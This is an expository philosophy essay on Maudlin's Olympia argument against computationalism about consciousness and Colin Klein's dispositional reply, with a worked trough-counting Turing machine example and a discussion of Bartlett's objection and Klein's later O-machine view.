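# Colin Klein's Dispositional Reply to Maudlin's Olympia Argument

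## Maudlin's argument and the Olympia machine

Computationalism about consciousness is the view that running the right program is enough to have a conscious experience. If it is true, anything that runs the program a brain runs during a toothache also has a toothache, whether it is made of neurons, silicon or clockwork. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Tim Maudlin argued that no theory of this kind can be right. His argument uses an imaginary machine, Olympia, that runs its program while almost all of its parts stay idle. In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008), Colin Klein replied that computationalists can avoid the difficulty by adopting a dispositional account of what it is for a physical system to run a program. The dispute is over whether machinery that does nothing during an experience can affect whether the experience occurs.

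### Programs and the systems that run them

Maudlin works with Turing machines, abstract devices that Alan Turing described in the 1930s to make precise the idea of following a procedure. A Turing machine has a tape with many addresses, each holding a symbol (here one of two), a head that reads and writes one address at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its machine table lists, for each combination of internal state and symbol read, what the machine writes, where the head moves and which state comes next. Given a starting state, the table determines everything the machine does on its actual tape and what it would have done on any other.

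Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract program it runs. Implementing a machine table requires very little of a system's physics. Maudlin contrasts this with Jerry Fodor's example of a valve lifter, which can be made of many materials but must deliver enough energy to lift a valve. A Turing machine has no comparable physical task. The system needs at least as many distinguishable states as the table has, the ability to read and change its tape, and enough structure to make the right counterfactuals true, which here are statements about what would have happened if the input had been different.

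Most philosophers insist on the counterfactuals because implementing a program would be far too easy without them. Suppose a system ran a program whenever its successive physical states could be paired with the program's successive states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. If its first and third temperatures are labeled 0 and its second and fourth 1, the rock has computed 0101. Hilary Putnam proved a general version of this result in 1988. Because the outside world constantly acts on a rock, it is never in exactly the same total state twice, so the seven one-minute stages it goes through from 12:00 to 12:07 are all distinct. If the odd-numbered stages are grouped as A and the even-numbered ones as B, the rock has run a program that goes ABABABA. A suitable grouping exists for any finite-state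 program that takes no input. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. Ian Hinckfuss's example, which William Lycan published in 1981, was a pail of water, where so much happens at the microscopic scale that it might by chance realize a human program for a short while. If such accidental matches count as running a program, a computationalist about consciousness must be ready to attribute experiences to rocks and pails of water.

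Chalmers (1996) points out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's construction captures only the states a program goes through on one particular run. In slightly different surroundings the rock would have gone through different states, and nothing in it corresponds to the table entries that the run never used. Chalmers therefore requires that, for every entry in the table, the system would make the transition if it were in the relevant state. For programs without input this requirement is still weak, since anything that contains a clock and a dial can meet it. Input makes it harder to meet, because one state must then lead to different successors depending on the input. Even so, a system with a dial and a memory of all its inputs implements every finite-state program that shares its input-output behaviour. For Chalmers the real constraint comes from programs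 whose states have many components, each corresponding to a separate region of the system and able to vary independently of the others. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012) he estimates that a program whose states have 1,000 components, with ten possible values each, imposes at least 10^1000 conditions on a system, and he sees no reason to suppose that a wall satisfies them. Searle had allowed that a tighter definition could probably rule out the wall, but held that computation would still depend on an observer's interpretation. In *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, Bartlett (2012) uses the name "input sensitivity requirement" for the rule that a system computes only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs.

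### Three claims that conflict

The input sensitivity requirement is harmless for a calculator, but Maudlin's argument shows that it causes problems when a program is supposed to produce an experience. He ascribes two claims to the computationalist and adds a third that he thinks is nearly inescapable.

- Sufficiency: for any type of conscious experience there is some program π, some state of the tape τ and some sequence of machine states such that any machine that goes through that sequence in running π on τ has the experience while it does so.
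- Necessity: a physical system has the experience only if one can correctly describe it as a Turing machine performing some nontrivial computation.
- The activity thesis (Maudlin's own name is "supervenience thesis"): two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, in that period.

Sufficiency is computationalism about consciousness. Necessity is a further claim that a computationalist could in principle drop. Maudlin thinks dropping it would remove the core of the theory, because if something with no interesting computational structure could be conscious, computation would not be essential to consciousness.

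Maudlin gives several reasons for the activity thesis. Experiences happen at particular times. Sam, for example, has a toothache at 12:05, and Sheila spends five minutes wondering about Fermat's last theorem. The natural explanation is that an experience depends on what the brain is doing at the time. Stimulating a particular area of the brain immediately produces a pain or a visual experience, and electroencephalograph recordings show that types of mental activity correlate with types of brain activity. The argument also needs only a modest application of the thesis, which is that placing an entirely inert object next to a system, with no causal contact between them, neither creates nor destroys an experience. A pain consists entirely in someone's feeling it, so it is hard to see how an object that exerts no influence at that moment could add to the pain or take it away. These reasons do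 not prove the thesis, and Maudlin calls it substantive.

### Building the machine

Maudlin wants to find the machine that can run π on τ with the least physical activity. He gives no weight to the feeling that hoses and troughs are the wrong stuff for a mind, since he finds it no easier to understand how nerve impulses give rise to toothaches than how pulses of water might. He also rules out some easy tricks. A rock that sits on a table for one minute and then for another does not count as having changed its machine state. Each tape address must be a distinct object whose content is determined by its own physical condition, and the definition of the machine's state may not refer to the state of the tape.

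Maudlin's argument starts with Klara, an ordinary computer running the program π. (Klara and Olympia are named after characters in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*.) Klara can be made of any material; Maudlin imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, with a full trough standing for one symbol and an empty trough for the other. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes by filling or draining it.

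As a simple example, let π be a program with four states, q0 to q3, and so eight table entries. It stands in for a program rich enough for experience, which nobody supposes π is. When Klara finds a full trough, it empties the trough and advances by one state, with q3 leading back to q0. When it finds an empty trough, it changes nothing. Either way, it then moves to the next trough, so π in effect counts full troughs in fours. Let τ be full, empty, full, full, empty. Klara starts in q0, goes to q1 at trough 1, stays in q1 at trough 2, reaches q2 at trough 3 and q3 at trough 4, and stays in q3 at trough 5. The run uses five of the eight entries, but not those for q0 on empty, q2 on empty and q3 on full.

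This program visits its troughs from left to right. Most programs jump between troughs, so Maudlin rearranges the tape for them. He gives Klara a map of the addresses, which allows the troughs to stand in any order without affecting the computation, and lines them up in the order the run visits them. Where the run returns to an address, he adds another trough at the later position and connects the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together and count as a single address. Klara's head then only moves right along the row, however complicated the calculations behind each step.

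A far simpler device could make the same changes to the water. Maudlin's armature is an arm that travels from left to right. It strikes rods to drain the troughs that the run empties, and its hose fills the troughs that the run fills, while barriers keep the water out of the others. For the small example, the armature needs no hose, and it needs emptying rods only at troughs 1, 3 and 4. It passes through a distinct physical state at each trough, but it is not running π, because it makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain. If trough 2 were full, it would leave the water there. Maudlin says that at best it computes a constant function, which gives the same output for any input. (Strictly, this holds only if the arm empties or fills every trough, an addition that he mentions in a footnote and that does not affect the construction.) By the necessity claim, a computation this trivial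 cannot support an experience.

The armature is not sensitive to the tape, so Maudlin adds parts that provide this sensitivity but do not move during the run on τ. Each trough gets a float, which a latch holds at the level the water should have when the armature arrives in that run. The armature releases the latch before it does anything to the water. If the water is at that level, the float stays where it is; otherwise it rises or falls.

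When a float moves, it has to start machinery that can continue the computation correctly from that point. Maudlin numbers the visited addresses from 0 to N and builds N + 2 copies of Klara. The example has five troughs, so N is 4 and there are six copies. One copy stands at each trough, in the state Klara would be in on reaching it, with a block of wood jamming its gears. A chain connects the block to the float. The sixth copy waits in the final state and starts if the armature completes its trip. A return chain shuts the armature down as soon as any copy starts.

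| Trough | Content in τ | State on arrival, and state of the copy waiting there | Armature | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | q0 | empties it | up |
| 2 | empty | q1 | does nothing | down |
| 3 | full | q1 | empties it | up |
| 4 | full | q2 | empties it | up |
| 5 | empty | q3 | does nothing | down |
| end of row | – | q3 (sixth copy) | stops | – |

When trough 2 is full, the armature empties trough 1 and then releases the latch at trough 2. The float rises, the chain pulls out the block, and the copy waiting in q1 starts up while the armature stops. This copy empties trough 2 and goes into q2, then reaches q3 at trough 3 and q0 at trough 4. Trough 5 is empty, so the run ends in q0, which is correct for four full troughs. There are 32 ways of filling five troughs, and τ is the only one for which the armature completes the run without a copy. The copy at trough 1 takes over for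 sixteen of the others, and the copies at troughs 2, 3, 4 and 5 take over for eight, four, two and one.

Maudlin defines Olympia, the whole assembly, as being in a given state of π if an unblocked copy of Klara is in that state, or if the armature is running and passing over a trough at which Klara would have been in that state. Olympia is thus in q1 while the armature is over trough 2 or trough 3. Under this definition, Olympia goes through the right states and makes the right changes on every tape. In Maudlin's view, being programmed with π is just having the dispositions to do so.

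### The contradiction

When Olympia runs on τ, the armature crosses the row, three troughs drain, and the latches open and close. Nothing else happens until the armature reaches the end. The floats stay still, the chains stay slack, and the gears inside the copies of Klara are motionless and do not touch one another.

The sufficiency claim implies that Olympia has the experience, because it is running π on τ. If we disconnect the copies and send the armature across again, the necessity claim implies that there is no experience, because the armature alone performs at most a trivial computation. Yet the physical activity was the same both times, so the activity thesis implies that the experiences were the same too. The three claims therefore cannot all be true. Klein calls this the superfluous structure problem. Experience seems to depend only on activity, but computation seems to depend on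 inactive structure as well, so experience apparently cannot depend on computation.

Removing so much clockwork might seem bound to disturb something, so Maudlin describes two much smaller changes. In one, he adds a second block to each copy of Klara. This block is a thin piece of metal suspended between the gear teeth, touching nothing. If a float pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal. The copies can therefore no longer take over, and the computationalist has to say that Olympia's experience has gone, although the metal exerts no force on anything during the run on τ.

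In the other case, Olympia runs on τ again and again while its chains rust. At first every run produces a toothache. Eventually the chains are so weak that they would snap if a float pulled on them, and from then on, according to the computationalist, there is no toothache. No physical event marks this change. If only the chain at trough 2 in the small example had rusted this badly, Olympia would go wrong on eight of the 32 tapes and get the other 24 right, including τ. Is it still running π when it runs on τ? Maudlin's argument depends on the computationalist saying that damage to unused parts can end the computation, and Klein disagrees with him on this point in his account of implementation.

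### Does the activity really stay the same?

A computationalist might reply that the physical activity differs between the two runs simply because different counterfactuals are true of the machine. Maudlin objects that anyone can save a theory by building whatever is convenient into the notion of physical activity. A Cartesian dualist could declare that every difference in an immaterial soul is also a difference in physical activity. Maudlin then offers a counterexample from Kevin Kelly. Suppose someone launches the ball in a deterministic pinball game, removes some pins that it never touched or came near, and launches it again in the same way. The ball follows the same path, and a physicist would explain the path in the same terms. But a launch towards the gap would now turn out differently, so the counterfactuals have changed even though the process has not. This seems right about pinball,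 but Maudlin gives no exact definition of physical activity and relies on our being able to judge in particular cases whether the activity is the same.

The alternative is to give up the activity thesis, but this has awkward consequences. Maudlin imagines researchers who record the firing of every neuron in a brain over two periods and find an exact match. They would infer that the person had the same experience twice. A computationalist who rejects the activity thesis would have to hesitate, in case a synapse that played no part in either episode had failed in between. Computationalists also rely on similar intuitions when they argue that replacing someone's neurons one by one with silicon parts would leave the mind intact. If an untouched strip of metal can abolish a toothache, replacing axons with copper wires might also affect experience. Chalmers, who treats counterfactuals as part of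 computational organization, remarked in 1996 that Maudlin's argument needed its own in-depth treatment; Barnes and Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, had already published objections.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Maudlin's argument leaves open the possibility that a non-biological brain could be conscious, such as one made of silicon or one in which pulses of water travel through pipes. In both, something still passes between the parts in the same pattern as impulses between neurons. Olympia lacks that pattern of causal interaction and keeps only the counterfactual connections. An intact chain lying slack carries information about the trough to the blocked copy because it would have pulled the block if the trough had been different, even though nothing travels along it. Maudlin rejects the idea that such connections could be enough for consciousness.

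He does think the trouble spreads beyond consciousness. Intelligence and understanding are more like capacities than toothaches are, so one might expect them to depend on idle structure, but people exercise capacities in particular acts. An Olympia built for a problem-solving program would solve its problem intelligently with the second blocks out and stupidly with them in, by exactly the same movements. This is less troubling than the toothache case, because whether someone solved a problem intelligently or by luck plausibly does depend on how they would have handled a slightly different one. Maudlin himself grants that present intelligence depends on counterfactuals in a way that present itches do not.

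Computational structure may still be necessary for consciousness. Maudlin never suggests that counterfactuals or dispositions are irrelevant to the mind. He proposes that if a system must run a certain kind of program to be intelligent or conscious, then its physical activity must directly support the counterfactual relations that make up the program. He thinks the activity in a brain does this, because computational and causal structure are closely intertwined there. In Olympia, the armature carries out the activity, but the blocked copies of Klara support the counterfactuals.

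## Klein's account of implementation as a disposition

Maudlin's three claims lead to a contradiction only if we also assume that a system must be able to run a program on every other tape in order to run it on this one. Without that assumption, a strip of metal between idle gears would not end the computation, and so could not end a toothache. Klein rejects the assumption, arguing that a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, and that computationalists who accept this can keep their theory of consciousness.

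### What changes and what stays

Klein states the superfluous structure problem as a mismatch between consciousness, which supervenes on activity, and computation, which supervenes on structure. If consciousness supervenes on activity, there can be no difference in experience without some difference in what is going on. The same problem would arise for a computational analysis of anything else whose properties depend on actual activity.

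Klein accepts the thesis that experience depends only on activity, whereas another computationalist could reject it and accept that an untouched strip of metal can affect an experience such as a toothache. Klein instead revises the claim that computation depends on idle structure. But as Bartlett points out, without the input sensitivity requirement, computationalism moves towards panpsychism, the view that mentality is everywhere. So Klein needs a condition for implementation that ignores unused machinery but still excludes rocks and pails of water.

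### Having a disposition and manifesting it

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines a disposition as a property or state that makes some further behaviour possible, usually in specific kinds of circumstances. That behaviour is called the disposition's manifestation, and it need not occur. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers think of the disposition as a persisting state of the object, so a standing disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way when a certain condition arises.

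Dispositions seem at first unsuitable for someone who accepts the activity thesis. An object seems able to have its dispositions whatever it actually does, and objects can differ in their dispositions only in what they might do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on dispositions describes this as a mysterious way for objects to differ. Maudlin's strip of metal makes this kind of difference. If experience depended on which dispositions a system has, appealing to dispositions would not help Klein.

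A disposition manifests, however, at a particular time. When a sugar cube dissolves in a cup of tea, its solubility manifests but its brittleness does not, and a cube that had lost its brittleness could dissolve in the same way. On Klein's theory, computing depends only on how the intrinsic properties of the machine's material change during the run. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of how it is in itself, whatever its surroundings.

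The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on computation credits Klein with this account and states it as a condition on each step of a program. When the program goes from state s1 to state s2, a physical system in the state corresponding to s1 must manifest a disposition to change to the state corresponding to s2. The change must come from this disposition, so a system that merely happens to make the change does not meet the condition.

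This condition could be read as a plain if-then statement about a particular run, which places no requirement on table entries that the run never reaches. It could also be read as a statement about every state the system might have been in, which would cover the whole table and bring back the input sensitivity requirement. Klein needs the narrower reading, since he allows a system to implement a program on some inputs and not others.

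Appealing to dispositions is different from simply requiring fewer counterfactuals, because a counterfactual can be true of a thing thanks to something outside it. A glass packed in foam would survive a fall, but it is still fragile, because the foam changes what would happen without changing the glass. A sturdy mug wired to a small explosive would shatter if dropped, but it is not fragile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts that appeal to dispositions may therefore do better than purely counterfactual ones at excluding unwanted implementations, and Klein argues for preferring them.

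### A machine with only five entries

The trough-counting program shows what this account allows. As before, the program empties a full trough and advances by one state, and it leaves an empty trough alone. Its table has eight entries, and the run on τ uses five of them. Let S be a machine with all eight entries, and let S′ be a machine with only those five.

On τ, which is full, empty, full, full, empty, S uses the entries for q0 on full, q1 on empty, q1 on full, q2 on full and q3 on empty. Removing the mechanisms for q0 on empty, q2 on empty and q3 on full gives S′. Each remaining mechanism gives the machine a standing disposition. For example, when S′ is in q1 and meets a full trough, it is disposed to empty the trough, go into q2 and move on.

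On τ, S′ goes through the same states as S and drains troughs 1, 3 and 4, but it breaks down on most other tapes. If F stands for a full trough and E for an empty one, S′ can handle 5 of the 32 possible tapes: FEFFE (which is τ), FFFEE, FEEFF, FEEEF and FEEEE. Sixteen tapes begin with an empty trough, and S′ stops there immediately because it has no response to an empty trough in q0. On seven more tapes it stops in q2 at an empty trough, and on the remaining four it stops in q3 at a full one. One of these four is FFFFE, which differs from τ only at trough 2. S′ drains the first three troughs and stops at the fourth in q3, whereas S would have drained the fourth as well and gone into q0.

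The input sensitivity requirement implies that S is running π on τ and S′ is not. On Klein's account both are running it, because the same five dispositions manifest in the same order. The three extra dispositions of S never manifest on this tape. Suppose π is rich enough to produce a toothache when it runs on τ. Both machines then have the toothache. The activity thesis also implies this, because both machines do the same things. Both implement π episodically, meaning that they run it on a particular input, whether or not they could run it on every input. Klein suggests that such episodes of computation can correspond to episodes of experience.

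S′ is still sensitive to its tape. If trough 2 is full, S′ empties it, whereas Maudlin's armature would pass over the water and carry on. The five dispositions make many counterfactuals true, including some about tapes that S′ cannot finish, but not all the counterfactuals that π's table implies.

On Klein's account, blocking the unused machinery makes no difference to the run on τ. Suppose someone slips strips of metal into the three mechanisms of S that this run never uses. One could say that the strips leave the dispositions in place and only stop them from manifesting, as foam around a glass does with its fragility, or that the machine as a whole has lost them. The answer matters for what S would do on other tapes, but the same five dispositions manifest on τ either way.

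Rust is a more serious change, because it alters the mechanisms themselves. Suppose the mechanism for q3 on full fails first, then the one for q2 on empty, then the one for q0 on empty. The number of tapes that S can handle falls from 32 to 26, then to 16, then to 5. Someone who insists on the whole table has to say that S stopped running π, and the toothache stopped, at the first failure, even though S still handled 26 tapes correctly, including τ. On Klein's account, the machine has become less versatile, but its run on τ and the toothache have not changed. Maudlin needs two runs with the same activity, only one of which is a computation of the right kind, and damage to the unused parts of S does not provide them.

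We have some independent reason to allow that a system can run a program without handling every input. A Turing machine has an unbounded tape, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no actual digital computer has unbounded memory. Real computers therefore fail on inputs that are too long for them, yet we still accept that they run their programs on short ones. A defender of the input sensitivity requirement can make an exception for running out of memory, but S′ is a much more drastic case, since it fails on 27 of 32 short tapes and more memory would not help.

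It is also less clear which program S′ is running, because its five entries leave the other three unspecified. Even if we consider only programs that always move one trough to the right, each missing entry could take eight forms, since the machine could leave the trough full or empty and then go into any of four states. That makes 512 programs, including π, that agree with S′ on its five entries. S′ also fully implements a smaller program that stops where π would continue. So a defender of the requirement can say that S′ is running this smaller program rather than π.

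I think the best answer open to Klein is that the experience goes with the episode, which is the same under all these descriptions.

A drawback of this is that two machines with quite different tables would have the same experience whenever their tables happened to prescribe the same steps, so only the part of the program that runs would matter for experience.

### Why a pail of water does not qualify

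The dispositional condition rules out accidental mimicry even if a machine has to process only one tape correctly. Suppose the water in a pail passes through six conditions that we can label q0, q1, q1, q2, q3 and q3, which is the right sequence for π on τ, while another part of the water matches the changes on the tape. The condition still excludes the pail, because the pail lacks standing dispositions that manifest at the right moment.

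The labels alone cannot settle the matter, since the run on τ uses each of its five entries only once, so we have to ask what produces each step. S′ contains a mechanism for q1 on full, which is present from the start of the run and operates at trough 3. The same mechanism would operate at trough 2 on FFFEE and at trough 5 on FEEEF. The pail has no corresponding mechanism. Its condition labeled q1 is followed by the one labeled q2 because of how its molecules happen to be moving. It has no stable tendency to take that step whenever it is in q1 and the matching part of the water represents a full trough. The molecules also have dispositions, but these do not correspond to the entries in the table.

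The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a rock warming in the morning sun. The rock moves from one temperature to the next because the sun heats it, not because being at the first temperature disposes it to reach the second. Like the other accounts that restrict the mapping between physical and computational states, the dispositional account still allows every physical system, including a rock, to perform at least some computations. Some philosophers find this too permissive, but a computationalist about consciousness can accept it as long as rocks do not run the programs that produce experiences.

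A case Maudlin discusses shows why the timing of the manifestation matters. In a story by Arnold Zuboff, cartridges replace the connections between a brain's neurons, and each cartridge stimulates its neuron when the other neurons would have done so. The pattern of firing survives, even when the neurons are scattered across the universe. Maudlin replies that the brain no longer runs the same program, because each neuron would now fire regardless of what the others did. Klein's condition gives the same result without appealing to the whole table, because although a neuron may keep its tendency to respond to signals from its neighbours, that tendency does not manifest when a cartridge sets the neuron off.

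| System | Dispositions matching π's table | Manifested on τ | Tapes it can handle | Runs π on τ if the whole table is needed? | Runs π on τ if only manifested dispositions are needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | eight | five | 32 of 32 | yes | yes |
| S′ | five | five | 5 of 32 | no | yes |
| Pail | none | none | none, except by accident | no | no |

### All the dispositions or only those exercised

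Maudlin also thinks that being programmed with π means having certain dispositions, but he requires them to cover every possible tape. On his account, a machine runs π on τ only if it passes through the right states, its head visits the right addresses and makes any changes there, and its physical state supports all the counterfactuals in the table. The number of counterfactuals grows quickly, because the table also specifies where the machine would have gone next from each state it might have entered.

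Maudlin asks for so much because labeling a physical state does not make it a machine state. The armature's position over a trough, for example, does not become q1 because someone calls it q1. For Maudlin, a physical state counts as a machine state only through its relations to the tape and to all the other states in the table. By that standard, the state of S′ we have been calling q3 is not the q3 of π, since it does not lead back to q0 at a full trough. But the worry about labeling seems to support a weaker demand. The states of S′ already respond to the troughs and lead to one another through working mechanisms, so calling them q0 to q3 is not arbitrary in the way it would be for the armature. It is harder to say whether that is enough to make them states of π in particular, because many other programs also fit them.

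Maudlin also distinguishes the capacity for consciousness from its exercise. A system has the capacity because it satisfies a suitable machine table, and it is actually conscious when it runs the program on a suitable tape. On this view, exercising the capacity requires having all of it. Klein's account separates the two, since S can run π on any tape and S′ on only a few, yet both exercise the same dispositions on τ. Both philosophers can agree that the pail runs no such program, and that a program runs on a machine because of the machine's dispositions. They disagree about whether the run on τ requires all eight dispositions in the table or only the five that manifest.

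## Bartlett's objection and Klein's later view of Olympia

Klein counts only the dispositions that manifest, so he can say that S and S′ have the same toothache on τ and that a pail of water passing through matching states has none. In 2012 Bartlett argued that Klein cannot say this and also keep the activity thesis. His argument depends on whether something could by accident do exactly what the machine does, not on idle machinery.

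### The argument from accidental mimicry

Applied to the trough-counting machine, Bartlett's argument has five steps.

1. S′ implements π on τ episodically and, if computationalism is true, has a toothache while it does so.
2. A pail of water could by accident go through the same activity as S′ over the same period.
3. By the activity thesis, the pail then has the same toothache.
4. On Klein's account S′ is computing and the pail is not, because no disposition matching π's table manifests in the pail.
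5. If the toothache depends on the computation, S′ has it and the pail does not, although their activity is the same. Klein's account therefore conflicts with the activity thesis, which it was meant to keep.

A computationalist could avoid the last step by giving up the necessity claim and accepting that the pail has a toothache without computing anything. But then the dispositional condition, which was meant to rule out experiences in pails of water, would determine only which systems compute, not which ones feel anything.

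Bartlett finds a better reply in two footnotes to Klein's 2008 paper, which suggest that dispositions partly make up the activity. S′ and the pail would then differ in activity, since only S′ manifests the five dispositions. Bartlett answers that this replaces physical activity with computational activity. The activity thesis was attractive because it concerned physical events that we can identify without asking what a system computes.

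He adds that the input sensitivity requirement would pass the same test. Someone who thinks that running π requires the whole table could say that all eight dispositions are part of the activity. Slipping a strip of metal between Olympia's idle gears would then change its activity, and Maudlin's contradiction would disappear without Klein's theory. The challenge is fair, and it is close to Maudlin's own complaint about convenient definitions of physical activity.

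### Could a pail do exactly what the machine does?

The second step is hard to grant because water molecules and clockwork move differently. A pail can easily share a sequence of labels with S′, but the activity thesis does not apply to systems that match only in how we label them. It applies only if the mimic shares the machine's physical activity, and the closer the mimic comes to that, the more of the machine's mechanisms it will contain. A mimic with the same gears exerting the same forces on one another would be another S′, and Klein would say that it computes.

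A more troublesome mimic is a twin of S′ in which a small motor on a timer drives each gear. The gears move as they do in S′ but don't push one another, much as Zuboff's cartridges make neurons fire without input from their neighbours. If activity is only the position of things at each moment, the gears of the two machines have the same activity, and Bartlett's conclusion follows. If activity also includes forces, they differ, because at trough 3 the water in S′ acts on the machinery through a float, while in the twin a motor drives it.

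Maudlin's own example does not raise this problem, because his strip of metal touches nothing and the runs with and without it therefore match in their forces as well as their movements. A defender of Klein can accept the activity thesis only for systems that match in both respects, which is all Maudlin's argument requires.

Bartlett could respond with a stranger mimic. Suppose the parts of the mechanism for q1 on full fall together by chance just before trough 3, work once, and fall apart again. While they work, they push and pull exactly as they do in S′. Klein's account excludes the pail because the pail lacks standing dispositions, but how long a mechanism survives before and after its only use looks like another fact about idle structure, so Klein would do better not to rely on it. If the mechanism is present during the step, the step manifests the right disposition, however briefly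 the system had it. A mimic made entirely of such mechanisms would compute by accident and have the toothache. This result is odd but far less damaging than toothaches in ordinary pails, because a lucky sequence of working mechanisms is a much greater coincidence than a lucky sequence of labels.

### Dispositions as part of the activity

Bartlett's objection that Klein has shifted from discussing physical activity to discussing computational activity depends on what it means for a disposition to be part of an activity. A glass is fragile because of the way its material holds together, which is the physical basis of the disposition. The fragility itself does not happen at a particular time, so it seems odd to include it in an activity.

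It would also make the activity thesis depend on unsettled metaphysics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as open questions whether every disposition needs a basis, whether all dispositions are intrinsic, and whether dispositions cause anything. If they cause nothing, dispositions added to the activity would influence the machine no more than Maudlin's strip of metal does.

A defender of Klein should appeal instead to the disposition's physical basis, and only while that basis is operating. For the disposition to respond to a full trough in q1, the basis is a set of gears and a float, which push on one another at trough 3. Anyone could describe this without knowing that S′ counts troughs, so the activity remains physical. This appeal also gives us a reason to treat the input sensitivity requirement differently. The gears for responding to a full trough in q3 push on nothing during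 the run on τ, so neither they nor a strip of metal hanging between them is part of the activity.

Bartlett's argument therefore succeeds against Klein only if activity is no more than a succession of states or movements. But rejecting that assumption has drawbacks. On the defence just given, it would not be enough for Maudlin's researchers to have two matching records of neural firing. They would also have to check that the neurons triggered one another in the same way both times. Dispositions also become less important to the theory, because the causal process determines what the experience depends on, and dispositions serve mainly to identify which program the process runs.

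### Does Olympia compute?

Comparing S with S′ does not show what Klein's account implies about Olympia itself. Klein gave only a conditional answer in a 2008 footnote, and he later gave Bartlett a correction. According to Bartlett, Klein's view is that the copies of Klara are not part of Olympia and that Olympia does not compute.

This departs from Maudlin's definition of Olympia as the whole assembly, but it fits the idea that parts that do nothing during a run cannot affect what the run is. It also removes Maudlin's contradiction, because Olympia has no toothache for the strip of metal to abolish, whether or not the copies are connected.

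Bartlett remarks that the view is hard to reconcile with episodic implementation. Without the copies, Olympia still drains the right troughs on τ, in the right order. If being unable to handle other tapes does not disqualify S′, it cannot disqualify Olympia either.

Klein can reply that the armature's movements, unlike those of S′, do not depend on the tape. Mallah (2007) makes a similar distinction in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*. He allows that a computer cut off from its back-up machinery may still run a program sufficient for consciousness, but he holds that a system that only "replays a movie", without checking at each step whether it has gone off course, does not.

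Olympia's floats complicate this reply. Once the armature has released the latch at a full trough, only the water holds the float up, so the assembly does test the tape. If we removed the copies and connected each float to a brake that stops the armature as soon as the float moves, the device would complete the run on τ but on none of the other 31 tapes. It would pass Mallah's test, and it is hard to see why handling one tape rather than five should matter on an account that permits episodic implementation.

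The braked armature still differs from S′ on τ. S′ is in q1 at troughs 2 and 3 with its gears in the same position both times, whereas the armature is in two different positions that only Maudlin's definition groups together as q1. Klein could therefore deny that the braked armature runs π, because no single physical condition of the armature corresponds to q1. But the device does seem to run some program, perhaps one with a separate state for each trough, so it is hard to maintain that Olympia, which tests the troughs in the same way, computes nothing.

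### Olympia as an O-machine

Klein later changed his position and held that Olympia does compute, but with a different architecture from a Turing machine's. In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), he argues that machines that only reproduce a pre-programmed series of changes belong with Turing's O-machines, even if they would behave like Turing machines in other circumstances.

Turing introduced O-machines in his 1938 doctoral dissertation. An O-machine is a Turing machine with one extra basic operation, which lets it query an oracle and receive the answer in a single step. The machine table determines when the machine queries the oracle and how it uses the answer, but not how the oracle produces it. An oracle may supply answers that no Turing machine could compute, but it does not have to. According to Standish's (2016) account of Klein's point in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*,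 Olympia's oracle consists of the output of an ordinary Turing computation. Standish concludes that Olympia does not perform the sort of computation on which consciousness might depend.

In the small example, the stored answers for τ are "empty it, leave it, empty it, empty it, leave it". We can describe the armature as looking up the answer at each trough, where the presence or absence of a rod encodes it. A program for this needs only one state, in which the machine gets the next instruction, carries it out and moves right. Whoever built the armature had to calculate beforehand where the rods should go, and that calculation is the one that counted full troughs.

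Klein bases this classification on an interventionist account of computational architecture. Interventionists understand causal structure through what would change if someone altered one thing and left the rest alone. For Klein, a machine's basic operations are the most basic places where one can intervene in this way. Two machines can therefore go through the same changes but have different architectures. Standish describes two programs, one combining two registers with "or" and the other with "and". If both registers contain "true", the programs produce the same machine state, but changing one register to "false" makes their results differ.

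A tape of five full troughs shows the contrast between Klara and the armature more clearly than τ does, because Klara then uses one table entry twice. Klara starts in q0 and returns to q0 after trough 4, so it uses the entry for q0 on full at troughs 1 and 5. If we change this entry so that Klara leaves the water alone but still goes into q1, both troughs stay full. An armature built for this tape has a separate rod at each trough, so removing the rod at trough 1 leaves that trough full but has no effect at trough 5.

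Connecting the copies of Klara does not change this. They respond to the water in a trough when the armature arrives, not to what it leaves behind, so a missing rod at trough 1 would not start any of them. With the copies connected, Olympia gives the right result on all 32 tapes. But during a run that matches its recording, one can still intervene only where one could in a replay device.

On both views, the idle copies cannot make Olympia a Turing machine running π. The armature's own activity is not computation on the view Bartlett reports, but it is computation of another kind on Klein's 2015 view. The later view still blocks Maudlin's contradiction, and it is easier to combine with episodic implementation because Klein does not have to explain why a machine that manages one tape computes nothing. Klein concludes that Olympia is no problem for arguments only about Turing machines and computationally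 equivalent architectures. If the sufficiency claim is about machines with the architecture of a Turing machine running π, it does not imply that Olympia has a toothache, with or without the copies.

For Klein's view to work, "equivalent" must mean more than producing the same output for every input, because an intact Olympia does that. A computationalist who follows Klein must say that experience depends on how a machine organizes its operations as well as on the results. Many would accept this, but it is more than Maudlin's sufficiency claim appears to require. Maudlin also defined Olympia's states in a way meant to show that Olympia runs π itself.

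The interventionist picture does not answer Bartlett's objection, either. A possible intervention is also something that might have happened but did not, so two systems could in principle go through the same movements and differ in where one could intervene. If experience depends on that difference, Klein still needs to explain why it is a difference in activity. The forces between working parts could again explain this, since changing Klara's entry for q0 on full changes a mechanism that operates during the run.

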